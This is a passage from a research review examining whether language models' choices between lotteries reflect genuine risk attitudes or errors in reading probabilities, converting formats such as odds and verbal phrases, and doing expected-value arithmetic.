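Yang and colleagues tested number handling separately from mathematical reasoning. They combined four ways of writing numbers from the Chinese school curriculum (integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation) with 17 tasks in arithmetic, comparison, the handling of single digits, and conversion between formats. They dropped the combinations that made no sense or were too complex, which left 41. For each remaining task and number length, they wrote 1,000 questions, with numbers of up to 20 digits in the harder tasks and 100 in the easier ones. They told the models, which included GPT-4o, two sizes of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, to answer without showing any working.

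Only seven of the 41 combinations are relevant to reading a lottery. Six involve picking the larger or smaller of two integers, decimals or fractions, and the seventh involves converting a fraction to a decimal. The better models, GPT-4o, its smaller version and Qwen2, compared integers accurately up to 20 digits, far longer than any payoff in the usual lottery experiments.

Decimals were harder. With numbers of up to ten digits, Llama 2 7B picked the larger one 44% of the time, Qwen2 7B 68% and Llama 3.1 8B 70%. Guessing would give 50%. When Yang and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, the scores rose to 68%, 100% and 88%. Qwen2 7B could evidently already order such decimals, so most of its earlier errors came from how it responded to the instruction without examples. An experimenter who saw the same model choose a 0.11 chance over a 0.9 chance could easily conclude that it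 cannot compare decimals.

Average accuracy on the tasks with fractions and scientific notation fell below 20%, even when the numbers had at most four digits. Many of these tasks test arithmetic, such as adding 3/8 and 2/5, so the average is weak evidence about whether a model knows that 3/5 is more than 3/8.

The models also did better at comparing integers of equal length with the same leading digits than integers of different lengths, although the first task looks harder. Yang and colleagues suggest that models make poor use of a number's length and compare digit by digit, which works when the digits already line up. This is consistent with the trouble models have comparing 0.9 and 0.11.

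*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower scores on its own benchmark, NumericBench. On the comparison questions, GPT-4o scored 31% with lists of numbers, 33% with stock data and 64% with weather data, where guessing would give 12.5% and the human testers scored 100%. The paper concludes that models are weak at recognising which of two values is greater, but the questions also test other abilities. A typical one asks for the position of the smallest number between the 20th and 80th places of a list, and the lists average about 3,700 tokens. A model has to find the right part of the list, keep count and match a position to one of eight options. Failing at any of these steps would lower the score, and a lottery with two or three probabilities requires none of them.

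### Models of 2025 and 2026

Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025 on decimals only, with up to 15 significant digits. For the comparison tasks they used lists of two to five numbers, many of them chosen to be nearly equal. They had the models pick the largest or smallest number in one task and the lettered interval that contains a number in another. They ran five of the models twice, once with as little reasoning as the model allows and once with a large budget of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before answering.

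| Model | Largest or smallest, little or no reasoning | Largest or smallest, full reasoning | Interval, little or no reasoning | Interval, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |

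Kreitner and colleagues regard comparison as effectively solved, and the results in the table support this for picking the largest or smallest number. Reasoning removed nearly all the remaining errors, but it raised GPT-5's token use from about 20 per question with minimal reasoning to 585 with full reasoning.

Without reasoning, DeepSeek v3.1 sorted whole lists correctly 99.6% of the time but named the right interval only 81.4% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick, which has no reasoning mode, sorted 95.6% of lists correctly and named the right interval 76.0% of the time. Since both models could order the numbers, many of the interval errors probably arose when the model had to convert its comparison into an answer letter. Forced-choice lottery questions also require a letter as the answer. A mistake in giving that letter would look like misreading, but it belongs to the last of the four steps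 in a choice.

The available scores for models released in 2026 come from Ni, who ran the Number Cookbook benchmark on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Ni also tested Gemini 3, released in November 2025. On the shorter numbers, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer 76.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 82.2%. Gemini 3 scored 92.5% with minimal thinking and 86.4% with high thinking. On longer numbers, high thinking raised Gemini 3's score from 63.4% to 85.0% but used about 21 times as many tokens. These scores cover every task in the benchmark, including long multiplications. Ni reports that all the models did better on a group of tasks that includes comparison and conversion than on arithmetic, by about 19 points on the shorter numbers.

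Ni's figures may be unreliable. The preprint lists the wrong authors for Number Cookbook and gives the benchmark's number of combinations as 44 instead of 41. Some of its other results are hard to believe and may come from faults in the test procedure. For example, Gemini 3 with minimal thinking scores 26% on a set of school word problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher on a version with an extra clause than on the original. The study also predates GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, two of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested on lotteries.

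### How much error to expect with lottery numbers

The lottery questions described so far use whole percentages, such as 5%, 33% and 80%, and whole-number payoffs. The closest test of such numbers comes from *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), which gave Llama 3 8B pairs of integers from 0 to 999 that differed in a single digit. Each integer is one token for that model. It named the larger number in 94% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. A reasonable guess is that a small open model of 2024 misorders 3% to 6% of pairs of lottery percentages when asked directly. The best models of 2025 made almost no errors on much longer decimals, so they should rarely misorder whole percentages.

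For probabilities written as decimals, the estimated error rate of small 2024 models ranges from almost zero to about a third, depending on the model and on whether the prompt contains examples. These estimates come from numbers with up to ten digits, so they may overstate the problem for short decimals such as 0.9 and 0.11. The evidence is least certain for fractions, because the 2024 scores mix reading with arithmetic and Kreitner and colleagues did not test fractions. Lotteries rarely use scientific notation.

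### Ordering, size and sums

Almost all of this evidence concerns how models order probabilities, and a model can order them perfectly while misreading every one. For example, the risk-neutral agent from the previous section pulls every probability towards 50%, but its readings always rise with the true probability, so it would get every comparison question right. It would also pass the interval test if it misread the boundaries in the same way. Yet it shows the whole fourfold pattern. A comparison benchmark therefore cannot detect the error that best imitates human probability weighting.

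Checking that the probabilities sum to one is a different test, and it detects this agent's misreading only in some lotteries. In a lottery with two outcomes, the agent's readings always add up to 100%. For example, it reads chances of 5% and 95% as 14.6% and 85.4%. With three equally likely outcomes, it reads each chance as 39.8%, for a total of 119%. A model that notices no discrepancy in a two-outcome lottery has therefore given little evidence that it read either chance correctly. None of the benchmarks tests this check directly, although adding two or three whole percentages is well within the range that GPT-4o handled almost perfectly.

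Research on models' internal states suggests that ordering numbers and judging their size are partly separate. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fitted simple formulas, called probes, to estimate a number's magnitude from a model's internal states. Comparing two numbers by these estimates worked less well once they were within a factor of two of each other, and was no better than guessing when they were within about 15%. By that standard, 33% and 34% would be indistinguishable, and so would 80% and 90%. Probes trained to identify the larger number usually did better, and did much better in four of the seven open models. The study suggests this is probably because those models were carrying out the comparison the prompt asked for.

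Llama 3 8B's errors also suggest that it doesn't compare numbers by rough size. It did worst on pairs that differ in the hundreds, which would be the easiest to compare that way because they are at least 100 apart.

In a lottery prompt, researchers ask the model which option it prefers, not how the probabilities compare. A model that answers with a single token might then rely on something like the rough magnitude, making errors that the benchmarks don't measure. This is less of a concern for a model that writes out its working. Once it has written 0.05 × 100, the exact digits are in its context, and the experimenter can see any mistake in copying them.

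### From benchmark errors to choice errors

A low numeracy score explains a model's violation of expected utility only if the model misreads the numbers in that lottery and the misreading pushes its choice toward the violation. So if a model misorders the probabilities in 6% of a set of questions and violates expected utility in 30% of them, misordering can account for at most 6 of the 30 percentage points. This limit holds only if the experimenter measures both rates on the same numbers and the model misorders them no more often while choosing than when asked directly. An average score over 41 kinds of task, most of them irrelevant, does not provide such a limit.

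Misordering two percentages leads to the lower expected value in only one of the three pairs of lotteries that Ge and colleagues used. The first pair offers a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96. A model that misorders the percentages will see the 33% option as both likelier and larger, and will pick it, but that option has the slightly higher expected value. The second pair offers an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500, so there are no two uncertain chances to misorder. In the third, a 10% chance of 7 against a 20% chance of 4, misordering leads the model to the option with the lower expected value. The same holds when the payoffs become losses. So if a model departs from expected value on all three pairs, misordering can explain at most one of the departures.

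Misordering probabilities also can't explain the risk aversion that Mikaelson and colleagues found in GPT-4.1, because their lottery contains only one probability, 50%. An agent that shrinks probabilities towards 50% would read this one correctly too. A reading error could produce the result only if the model took 50% for a clearly smaller chance, and none of the benchmark results points to such an error. GPT-4.1 either made a mistake after reading the numbers or was averse to the risk.

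## The same probability as a percentage, a frequency, odds or a word

A 5% chance and a 1 in 20 chance are the same, so an expected utility maximiser that understands both formats makes the same choice whichever one the prompt uses. This property is called format invariance. If a model refuses a gamble at 5% but accepts it at 1 in 20, neither a utility function nor a probability weighting curve can explain the switch, because the outcomes and probabilities are the same in both formats. Changing the format can therefore expose misreading that would stay hidden if every question used percentages. A real taste for long shots should appear in every format, while a reading error will often affect some formats more than others.

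### What people do with percentages and counts

The idea comes from research on people. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, report that people generally see a "5% chance" as less likely or less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200". They give the direction of these effects but not their size. They also warn against comparing chances such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, because some readers think 700 means the larger risk.

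Ratio bias is the tendency to favor a chance stated with a larger first number. In a 1994 experiment, Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein paid people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean and let them choose the bowl. One bowl had 1 red bean in 10 (10%), and the other had more red beans but a smaller share of them, such as 7 in 100 (7%). People often drew from the second bowl. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans, so they picked a dominated option despite reading the numbers correctly.

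Natural frequencies, which are counts of how many cases fall into each group, help people work out conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has it. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of women without it. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of them test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people reasoned correctly on problems like this 16% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. The counts help because they already include how common the disease is, which saves a multiplication. A simple lottery has no such step, so this finding gives no reason to expect that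 "1 in 20" is easier to use than "5%".

### How to test a model for format invariance

Suppose a model chooses between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure sum. The experimenter first adjusts the sure sum until the model takes the lottery about half the time. Otherwise, the model might refuse the lottery in every format and look consistent even if it misread half of them.

The next step is to write the same lottery as 5%, 0.05, 1 in 20, 50 in 1,000, odds of 19 to 1 against, and a phrase such as "very unlikely". Everything else stays the same, including whether the prompt mentions the chance of winning nothing. Half the prompts list the lottery first and half list the sure sum first, which cancels position bias. The experimenter asks each version many times in fresh sessions and compares how often the model takes the lottery. (A list of past outcomes can also convey a probability, but the model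 then has to estimate it by counting, so arithmetic errors come in as well.)

Choice rates will differ between formats by chance even if the format has no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of taking the lottery in each of two formats and the experimenter collects 50 answers per format, the observed rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. With six formats, the highest and lowest rates will differ by about that much or more roughly a third of the time. The experimenter can guard against this by running one format twice, as if it were two, and counting a format effect only when the gap between formats clearly exceeds the gap between the repeats.

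At low temperature, a tiny effect of wording can look like a complete reversal of the model's choice. Suppose the log-odds of taking the lottery are 0.1 in one format and −0.1 in another. At temperature 1, the model takes the lottery about 52% of the time in the first format and 48% in the second. Near temperature 0, it always takes the lottery in the first format and never in the second. Repeats of either format agree perfectly, so sampling noise can't explain the reversal.

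The last step is to ask the model in a fresh session to convert the probability, for example by asking what percentage corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 against. If the model answers 95%, it has read the odds backwards, and if it also pays nearly $95 for the lottery, the misreading explains the choice. If it answers 5% but still takes the lottery more often than when the prompt says 5%, it can translate the odds and the format has affected a later step. A model can make a translation error that has nothing to do with its choice, so it is important to check that the choice moves in the direction of the mistaken number.

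A correct conversion isn't conclusive either, because a model may convert odds when asked but fail to do so when choosing. A further check is to have the model state the percentage just before it chooses. If the format effect then disappears, the model probably wasn't converting the odds before.

Mixing formats in one question gives a stricter test. When both options pay $100, a 9 in 100 chance is dominated by a 1 in 10 chance, and a model that takes it has made an error whatever its attitude to risk. A large enough format effect always leads a model to choose dominated options. For example, a model that values a 1 in 20 chance of $100 at $7 and a 6% chance of $100 at $6 will take the 1 in 20 chance when choosing between them, although it is smaller.

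### When a correct translation does not remove the effect

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in the United Kingdom tickets for lotteries that paid 200 pence or nothing, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket (its certainty equivalent). Fifty-one participants saw the chances of winning as percentages (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99%). The other 149 saw phrases from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, such as "likely" for 75%, and later wrote down the percentage they thought each phrase meant. Their answers for "likely" averaged 69% and ranged from 25% to 100%.

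Bodenberger and Thommes then restricted the comparison to people whose translations were close to the intended number, and matched the two groups on age and gender. The phrases still lowered prices at two of the five levels, with no clear difference at the other three. "Likely" tickets sold for 23.5 pence less than 75% tickets, and "about as likely as not" tickets for 13.9 pence less than 50% tickets. For a risk-neutral seller, 23.5 pence corresponds to about 12 percentage points of probability.

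They attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probability. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% knows the guess could be wrong, and may reasonably want to avoid that uncertainty. This explanation applies only to vague formats, because "1 in 20" is as exact as "5%".

Both groups in the experiment asked about 75 pence for the ticket with a 1% chance, which was worth 2 pence on average. Many participants had probably misunderstood the selling procedure or answered carelessly. The two highest-scoring quarters on a short numeracy test asked 62 and 39 pence less for that ticket than the lowest-scoring quarter, which supports this explanation.

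### How models translate uncertainty phrases

For language models, the most direct evidence on phrases comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They inferred the percentage each phrase stood for from models' choices instead of asking models to translate it. Models chose between a stated chance of $100, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, and a chance of the same $100 described only by a phrase such as "unlikely". The researchers asked each question 256 times. A phrase's value was the percentage at which the model would pick each option half the time. Because the prize was the same on both sides, the shape of the model's utility function could not affect the result.

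Some models' values for these words are far from human ones. People in an earlier study put "likely" at 80% and "possible" at 60%. GPT-5 mini treated "likely" as about 50% and preferred a stated 5% chance to one described as "possible". Llama 3.1 8B placed seven phrases, from "uncertain" to "highly unlikely", all between 31% and 37%. Qwen2.5 7B put "likely" below 5% and "unlikely" at about 20%.

A low value can mean that the model translates the phrase as a small number or that it avoids vague options, as the human sellers did. Either could explain GPT-5 mini's treatment of "possible", and only asking the model to convert the word to a number would show which. A dislike of vagueness cannot explain Qwen2.5 7B's order, because "likely" and "unlikely" are both vague. The model either misunderstood the words or responded to something else in the prompt. In a pilot with longer phrases, it chose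 a 15% chance of $100 over an option that it was "extremely certain" to win. The models rank the strongest phrases reliably, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but Qwen2.5 7B does not rank the weaker ones reliably.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested the same skill without lotteries and reports that models reproduce the general structure of human readings of probability phrases but not their calibration. The models' bias was greater for negatively worded phrases than for positive ones such as "likely" and "probable", and did not depend on whether the event was desirable. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but did not correct the bias, and some models moved further from the human readings. A model can therefore give the same wrong translation every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the error.

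### Prospect theory with words in place of numbers

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model's attitude to risk stays the same when probabilities are given as phrases instead of numbers. They had five open models choose between lotteries in 35 pairs taken from an economics experiment with human subjects, first with numbers and then with phrases. They fitted prospect theory to the choices to estimate each model's utility exponent σ, loss factor λ and weighting exponent γ.

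Most lotteries had two outcomes, with chances of 10% and 90% or 30% and 70%, so each lottery needed two phrases. A model's values for two phrases rarely add up to 100%, so Wang and colleagues divided each value by the sum of the two. The table applies that rule to the phrases and values they report.

| Model | Phrases for 10% and 90% | Resulting probabilities | Phrases for 30% and 70% | Resulting probabilities |
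|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | very unlikely, almost certain | 26% and 74% | likely, almost certain | 32% and 68% |
| Mistral 7B | highly unlikely, almost certain | 22% and 78% | very unlikely, highly likely | 30% and 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | somewhat likely, highly likely | 12% and 88% | uncertain, almost certain | 30% and 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | very unlikely, almost certain | 11% and 89% | somewhat unlikely, highly likely | 32% and 68% |
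| Qwen2.5 32B | somewhat likely, almost certain | 32% and 68% | somewhat unlikely, probable | 29% and 71% |

The phrases match 30% and 70% well, but for three of the five models they match 10% and 90% poorly. For Qwen2.5 32B, the phrase that replaces 10% stands for a larger probability than the phrase that replaces 30%. In the first pair of lotteries, one option pays $40 with a 30% chance and otherwise $10, and the other pays $68 with a 10% chance and otherwise $5. Their expected values are $19.00 and $11.30, but with the probabilities that the phrases stand for, they become about $18.60 and $25.20. A risk-neutral model that understood the phrases exactly as Wang and colleagues assumed would correctly switch options. Some pairs of phrases also make little sense in English. In Llama's version, one outcome of a lottery is "likely" and the only other outcome is "almost certain".

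When phrases replaced the numbers in both options, the refitted γ rose from 0.75 to 1.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.90 to 1.74 for Qwen2.5 14B, but fell from 0.87 to 0.66 for Qwen2.5 32B. The utility exponent changed less in most models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models may choose differently when the same probability is expressed differently, and that a fitted parameter isn't necessarily a stable measure of a model's attitude to risk.

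These changes are limited evidence because only Mistral 7B met the paper's own standard for an acceptable fit both with ordinary numbers and with phrases in both options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed with numbers, so neither had a well-measured attitude to compare against the results with phrases. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B passed with numbers but failed with phrases in both options.

Mistral's γ rose from 0.58 to 1.33. At the first value, a 10% chance counts as about 19%, and at the second it counts as about 5%, so the model seems to go from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them. But the second fit assumes that "highly unlikely" means 22%, which the fitted curve weights as about 15%. A model that weights probabilities accurately but takes "highly unlikely" to mean 15% would give the phrase the same weight. The apparent change in attitude could therefore come from a seven-point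 gap between the assumed meaning of the phrase and the model's reading of it.

The prompts in this part of the study also told the models not to reason, and the published templates list the options in a fixed order, which does not correct for position bias. The results are therefore good evidence that small open models answering without reasoning choose differently when phrases replace numbers, but much weaker evidence about why they do.

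### Stating the chance of success or the chance of failure

A percentage can also be reworded as the chance of the opposite outcome. People are more likely to choose a treatment with a 95% survival rate than one with a 5% fatality rate, as Schneider and colleagues note. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this rewording on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. In one, a person considers putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The model recommends "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

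The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. The most common change, from "uncertain" with the success wording to "no" with the failure wording, accounted for 1,301 of the 2,153 changes. GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases, and Qwen3-VL 235B least often, in 22%. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did so in 33%.

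Zhang and colleagues also measured ordinary variation in three of the models, using 32 scenarios. Answers differed 7.1% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 34.3% of the time when it changed, which rules out chance as the explanation. The effect of wording on each answer may still be small. All the models ran at temperature 0, so if many answers were close to the line between "uncertain" and "no", a small difference in wording could change the output every time.

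The models rated the plan as riskier with the failure wording, and the increase was largest when the chance of success was 20%. The simplest misreading, overlooking the word "not", cannot explain most of this effect. A model that made this mistake would read an 80% chance that the plan will not succeed as an 80% chance of success, and its advice would become more favourable.

The wording may carry information. A person who reports the chance of failure may be worried, so an adviser might sensibly become more cautious. The scenarios allow such inferences because they give no exact payoffs and few details about the person's circumstances. A lottery with stated prizes leaves much less to infer, so the 32.4% figure is not an estimate of how often models would reverse their choices between gambles.

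Two remedies reduced the effect. When the prompt stated both probabilities, recommendations differed in only 6.7% of comparisons. But this made the two versions identical, so the 6.7% is just the rate at which a model gives different recommendations for the same wording. Stating both probabilities is useful for anyone building an advice tool, but it doesn't test whether models can treat different wordings alike. The other remedy kept the wordings different and told the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice. Recommendations still differed in 22.8% of comparisons, down from 34.2%.

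That instruction resembles a conversion question, and the remaining effect suggests that failure to subtract 40 from 100 is not the main problem. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the models calculated the other probability correctly. The answer format also put the recommendation before the explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning had to choose before it could write down the second probability.

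### Natural frequencies in models

Tests of natural frequencies on models have used Bayesian problems, not lotteries. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, gave one puzzle to Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. A card is hidden in one of three books, and 90% of the time it is in the book beside a cat. The cat says the card isn't there. It lies 20% of the time when the card is beside it and 10% of the time otherwise. Out of 100 cases, the card is beside the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of those. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. So the card is beside the cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat says it isn't.

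With no advice on method, two of four runs reached the right conclusion, one of them through bad reasoning. When Araya told the models to use natural frequencies, with or without imaginary plastic blocks to count, all nine runs reached the right conclusion. Several of the nine still made errors in their working, such as when DeepSeek R1 put the chance at 50% instead of 67%. The models also kept returning to percentages and Bayes' theorem, which Araya calls a bias towards symbolic reasoning.

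The improvement is weak evidence that frequencies help. It comes from one problem with one or two runs per model for each prompt, and every prompt asked whether the correct book was the right answer, which invites a "yes". The puzzle always stated its numbers as percentages, and Araya varied the method he recommended to the models, so the experiment does not test how models do when the numbers themselves are given as counts.

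An older example does use counts. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) includes ChatGPT's answer to the breast cancer problem with 10 in 1,000, 8 in 10 and 95 in 990. Counts make the calculation easier for people, but they gave the model little help because it converted them back into probabilities. It then treated the 95 in 990, which applies only to healthy women, as a share of all women. Its answer was 7.7%, close to the correct 7.8% only because nearly all the women in the problem are healthy.

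Newer models also have less to gain from natural frequencies. On a different set of Bayesian problems, *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior information, GPT-4 usually chose the right rule but made algebraic mistakes, and GPT-4o slightly outperformed people. Natural frequencies would help most with the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made.

### The formats without a direct test

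None of these experiments gives a model the same lottery in two exact numerical formats. They leave open whether a model would choose differently if a probability were written as 5% rather than 1 in 20, whether it would prefer 50 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 as ratio bias predicts, and how it would respond to odds. The human findings are a reason to run these tests, but they don't show how a model would respond. People may respond to counts because they imagine individual cases, and there is no evidence here that a model does anything similar.

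In the reading benchmarks, Qwen2 7B often misordered decimals when the prompt had no examples, so it could easily misread a lottery that uses 0.05 in place of 5%. Small models are more likely to misread odds. A model that treats odds of 19 to 1 against as 1 divided by 19 gets 5.3%, close to the correct 5%. The same mistake turns odds of 4 to 1 against from a 20% chance into 25%, and even odds from 50% into 100%. This error would make a risk-neutral model look as if it liked gambles, and the effect would grow with the probability. Human probability weighting, by contrast, mainly overweights small chances.

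Leading reasoning models make almost no errors on harder number tasks, so they should have no difficulty converting 1 in 20 to 5%. If their lottery choices still depended on how the probability was written, misreading would be an unlikely explanation.

### A misunderstanding or no settled preference

One explanation for a format effect is that the model has an attitude to risk but misreads the probability in some formats. If so, the effect should be concentrated in the formats it misreads, and its choices should agree across the formats it reads well. An experimenter could then discard the bad formats and measure the preference with the others. Qwen2.5 7B fits this explanation because it misorders "likely" and "unlikely", which is a comprehension problem whatever its attitude to risk.

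The other reading is that the model has no single underlying preference, because each wording produces its own. The model would then convert every format correctly and still choose differently, and no format would reveal its preferences better than the others. Some results point this way. GPT-5 changed its advice in a third of cases when the only change was whether the prompt stated the chance of success or the chance of failure, and it can surely convert a 60% chance of success into a 40% chance of failure. The portfolio choices of Llama 3.1 8B implied strong risk aversion in one layout and almost none in another, and the same equation fitted both equally well. However, neither result includes a check that the model can convert a lottery's probabilities between formats, so neither settles the question.

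Perfect invariance would be too strict a standard. People's choices also depend on format, as when they pick a bowl with more red beans over one with a better chance of drawing red, and economists still describe them as having preferences about risk. A format effect matters when it is large compared with the risk attitude that the experimenter wants to measure. Suppose a model values a 5% chance of $100 at $8 when the prompt says 5%, at $9 when it says 1 in 20, and at $8.50 when it gives the odds. The format changes the value by up to a dollar, but all three values are well above the expected value of $5, so the model is risk seeking in every format. If the values were $8, $4 and $6 instead, the model would be risk averse in one format and risk seeking in the other two, and a study that used only percentages would report a stable preference for long shots.

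## Arithmetic errors and the effect of letting models calculate

A model that has read every number correctly still has to multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the products. An arithmetic mistake can look like an attitude to risk, and if the model repeats the mistake, that attitude can look stable. Wang and colleagues gave language models a set of lottery questions that includes a good example.

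### One forgotten payoff in a price list

The questions form a price list, a series of choices in which one amount rises from row to row until the chooser switches from one option to the other. In the first list, the safer lottery always pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise, so it is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = $19 on average. The riskier lottery pays X with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise, and X rises from $68 to $1,700 over 14 rows. A risk-neutral chooser switches to the riskier lottery at X = $150, where it is worth 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 5 = $19.50 on average.

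Now suppose that another risk-neutral chooser forgets the $5. It values the riskier lottery at 0.1 × X and doesn't switch until $220.

| X | Riskier lottery, worked out in full | Riskier lottery without the $5 | Safer lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $17.00 | $12.50 | $19.00 |
| $150 | $19.50 | $15.00 | $19.00 |
| $185 | $23.00 | $18.50 | $19.00 |
| $220 | $26.50 | $22.00 | $19.00 |

An experimenter who fits the utility function x^r to the forgetful chooser's answers will find risk aversion, with r between 0.75 and 0.84. The mistake also looks like risk aversion in the second list of the set, which offers a 90% chance of $40 and otherwise $30, against a 70% chance of X and otherwise $5, with X rising from $54. A risk-neutral chooser takes the riskier lottery in every row, while the forgetful one switches to it only when X reaches $56. A chooser who makes no mistakes and has utility x^0.835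 gives the same answers as the forgetful one in all 28 rows.

Changing the forgotten payoff would distinguish the two choosers. If the $5 in the first list became $9, the chooser with utility x^0.835 would switch at $150, while the one that forgets this payoff would still switch at $220. Whether a chooser appears risk averse or risk seeking also depends on which payoffs it drops. One that drops the smaller payoff from both lotteries compares $12 with 0.1 × X and switches at $125, which looks like risk seeking.

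A forgotten payoff is not enough to explain Wang and colleagues' results. Most of their acceptable fits had a utility exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. A model with an exponent of 0.5 and accurate probabilities would choose the safer lottery until the riskier one's top prize reached $600, when the riskier lottery's expected value is $64.50 against $19. Other shortcuts could delay the switch that long. A model that compared only the worst outcomes, $10 and $5, would never switch.

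The models had no chance to avoid such shortcuts because they were told not to reason and to output only a label, and the open models could write at most eight tokens. Finding the higher expected value takes four multiplications and two additions. Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but prohibited them from calculating expected values, to match experiments in which people answer quickly and intuitively. The researchers acknowledge that this restriction may hold the models back artificially.

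The effect may have been large. The parameters fitted to GPT-5 mini imply that it treats a 10% chance as about 0.1% and leans towards the safer lottery in every row of the first list, even at $1,700, where the riskier one has an expected value of $174.50. GPT-5 mini can surely multiply 1,700 by 0.1, so its answers show how it chooses when it isn't allowed to calculate, not necessarily what it would choose after doing the sum.

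### Models that reason and models that reply

Ge and colleagues compared models that usually calculate with models that usually don't. They tested 20 models: seven commercial, seven open, and six partly trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They also gave the same lotteries to 360 people in the United States. The three pairs of lotteries had expected values of 33.00 versus 32.64, 4,000 versus 3,500, and 0.70 versus 0.80. Ge and colleagues posed each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three instructions about explaining the answer. They showed each lottery either as a description or as a list of past outcomes. These variations produced 324 questions for each model.

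The choices of the commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) correlated at 0.86 or more with the higher expected value. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlation was below 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower across the groups. The division remained when the wording of the prompt changed.

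The conversational models weren't simply copying people. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers had the highest correlation with the human answers, at 0.42. The human answers correlated at only 0.14 with the choice that had the higher expected value, probably because Ge and colleagues picked lotteries on which people tend to depart from that choice.

However, these correlations do not measure arithmetic. A chooser with utility x^r, who values losses as the mirror image of gains, picks the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs for any r between 0.73 and 1.24, so a correlation of 1 is compatible with moderate risk aversion. The square-root chooser does every sum correctly but picks the option with the higher expected value on only two of the six gain and loss questions, which gives a correlation of −0.33.

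The conversational models' sensitivity to the order of the options remains the stronger evidence of error. Ge and colleagues also count a model's choices as inconsistent when they don't reverse between gains and losses, but that measure is less useful here because expected utility permits such choices. A chooser who dislikes risk everywhere would take a sure gain of 3,500 over the gamble, and would also take a sure loss of 3,500 over the corresponding gamble on losses.

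Several of the open models come in both a conversational version and a version trained for mathematics or reasoning, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives the parameters Ge and colleagues fitted to choices between described lotteries. Their search capped precision at 1,000.

| Model | Utility exponent σ | Weighting exponent γ | Precision for gains | Precision for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
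| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, conversational | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In both Qwen pairs, the preference parameters hardly differ between the two versions, but precision is at least ten times higher in the mathematically trained one. The table is good evidence that the mathematically trained models choose more consistently, but weak evidence that training left their attitude to risk unchanged, because three pairs of lotteries barely constrain σ and γ.

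Olmo 3 is the most informative case because its developers built the conversational 7B model from an early version of the reasoning model, which had completed only the first stage of reasoning training. That early version already chose almost deterministically between described lotteries, with a precision of 1,000 for gains. After the first round of conversational training, precision fell to 309, meaning the model chose less consistently. It may have lost some skill, or it may have stopped working through the lotteries before answering.

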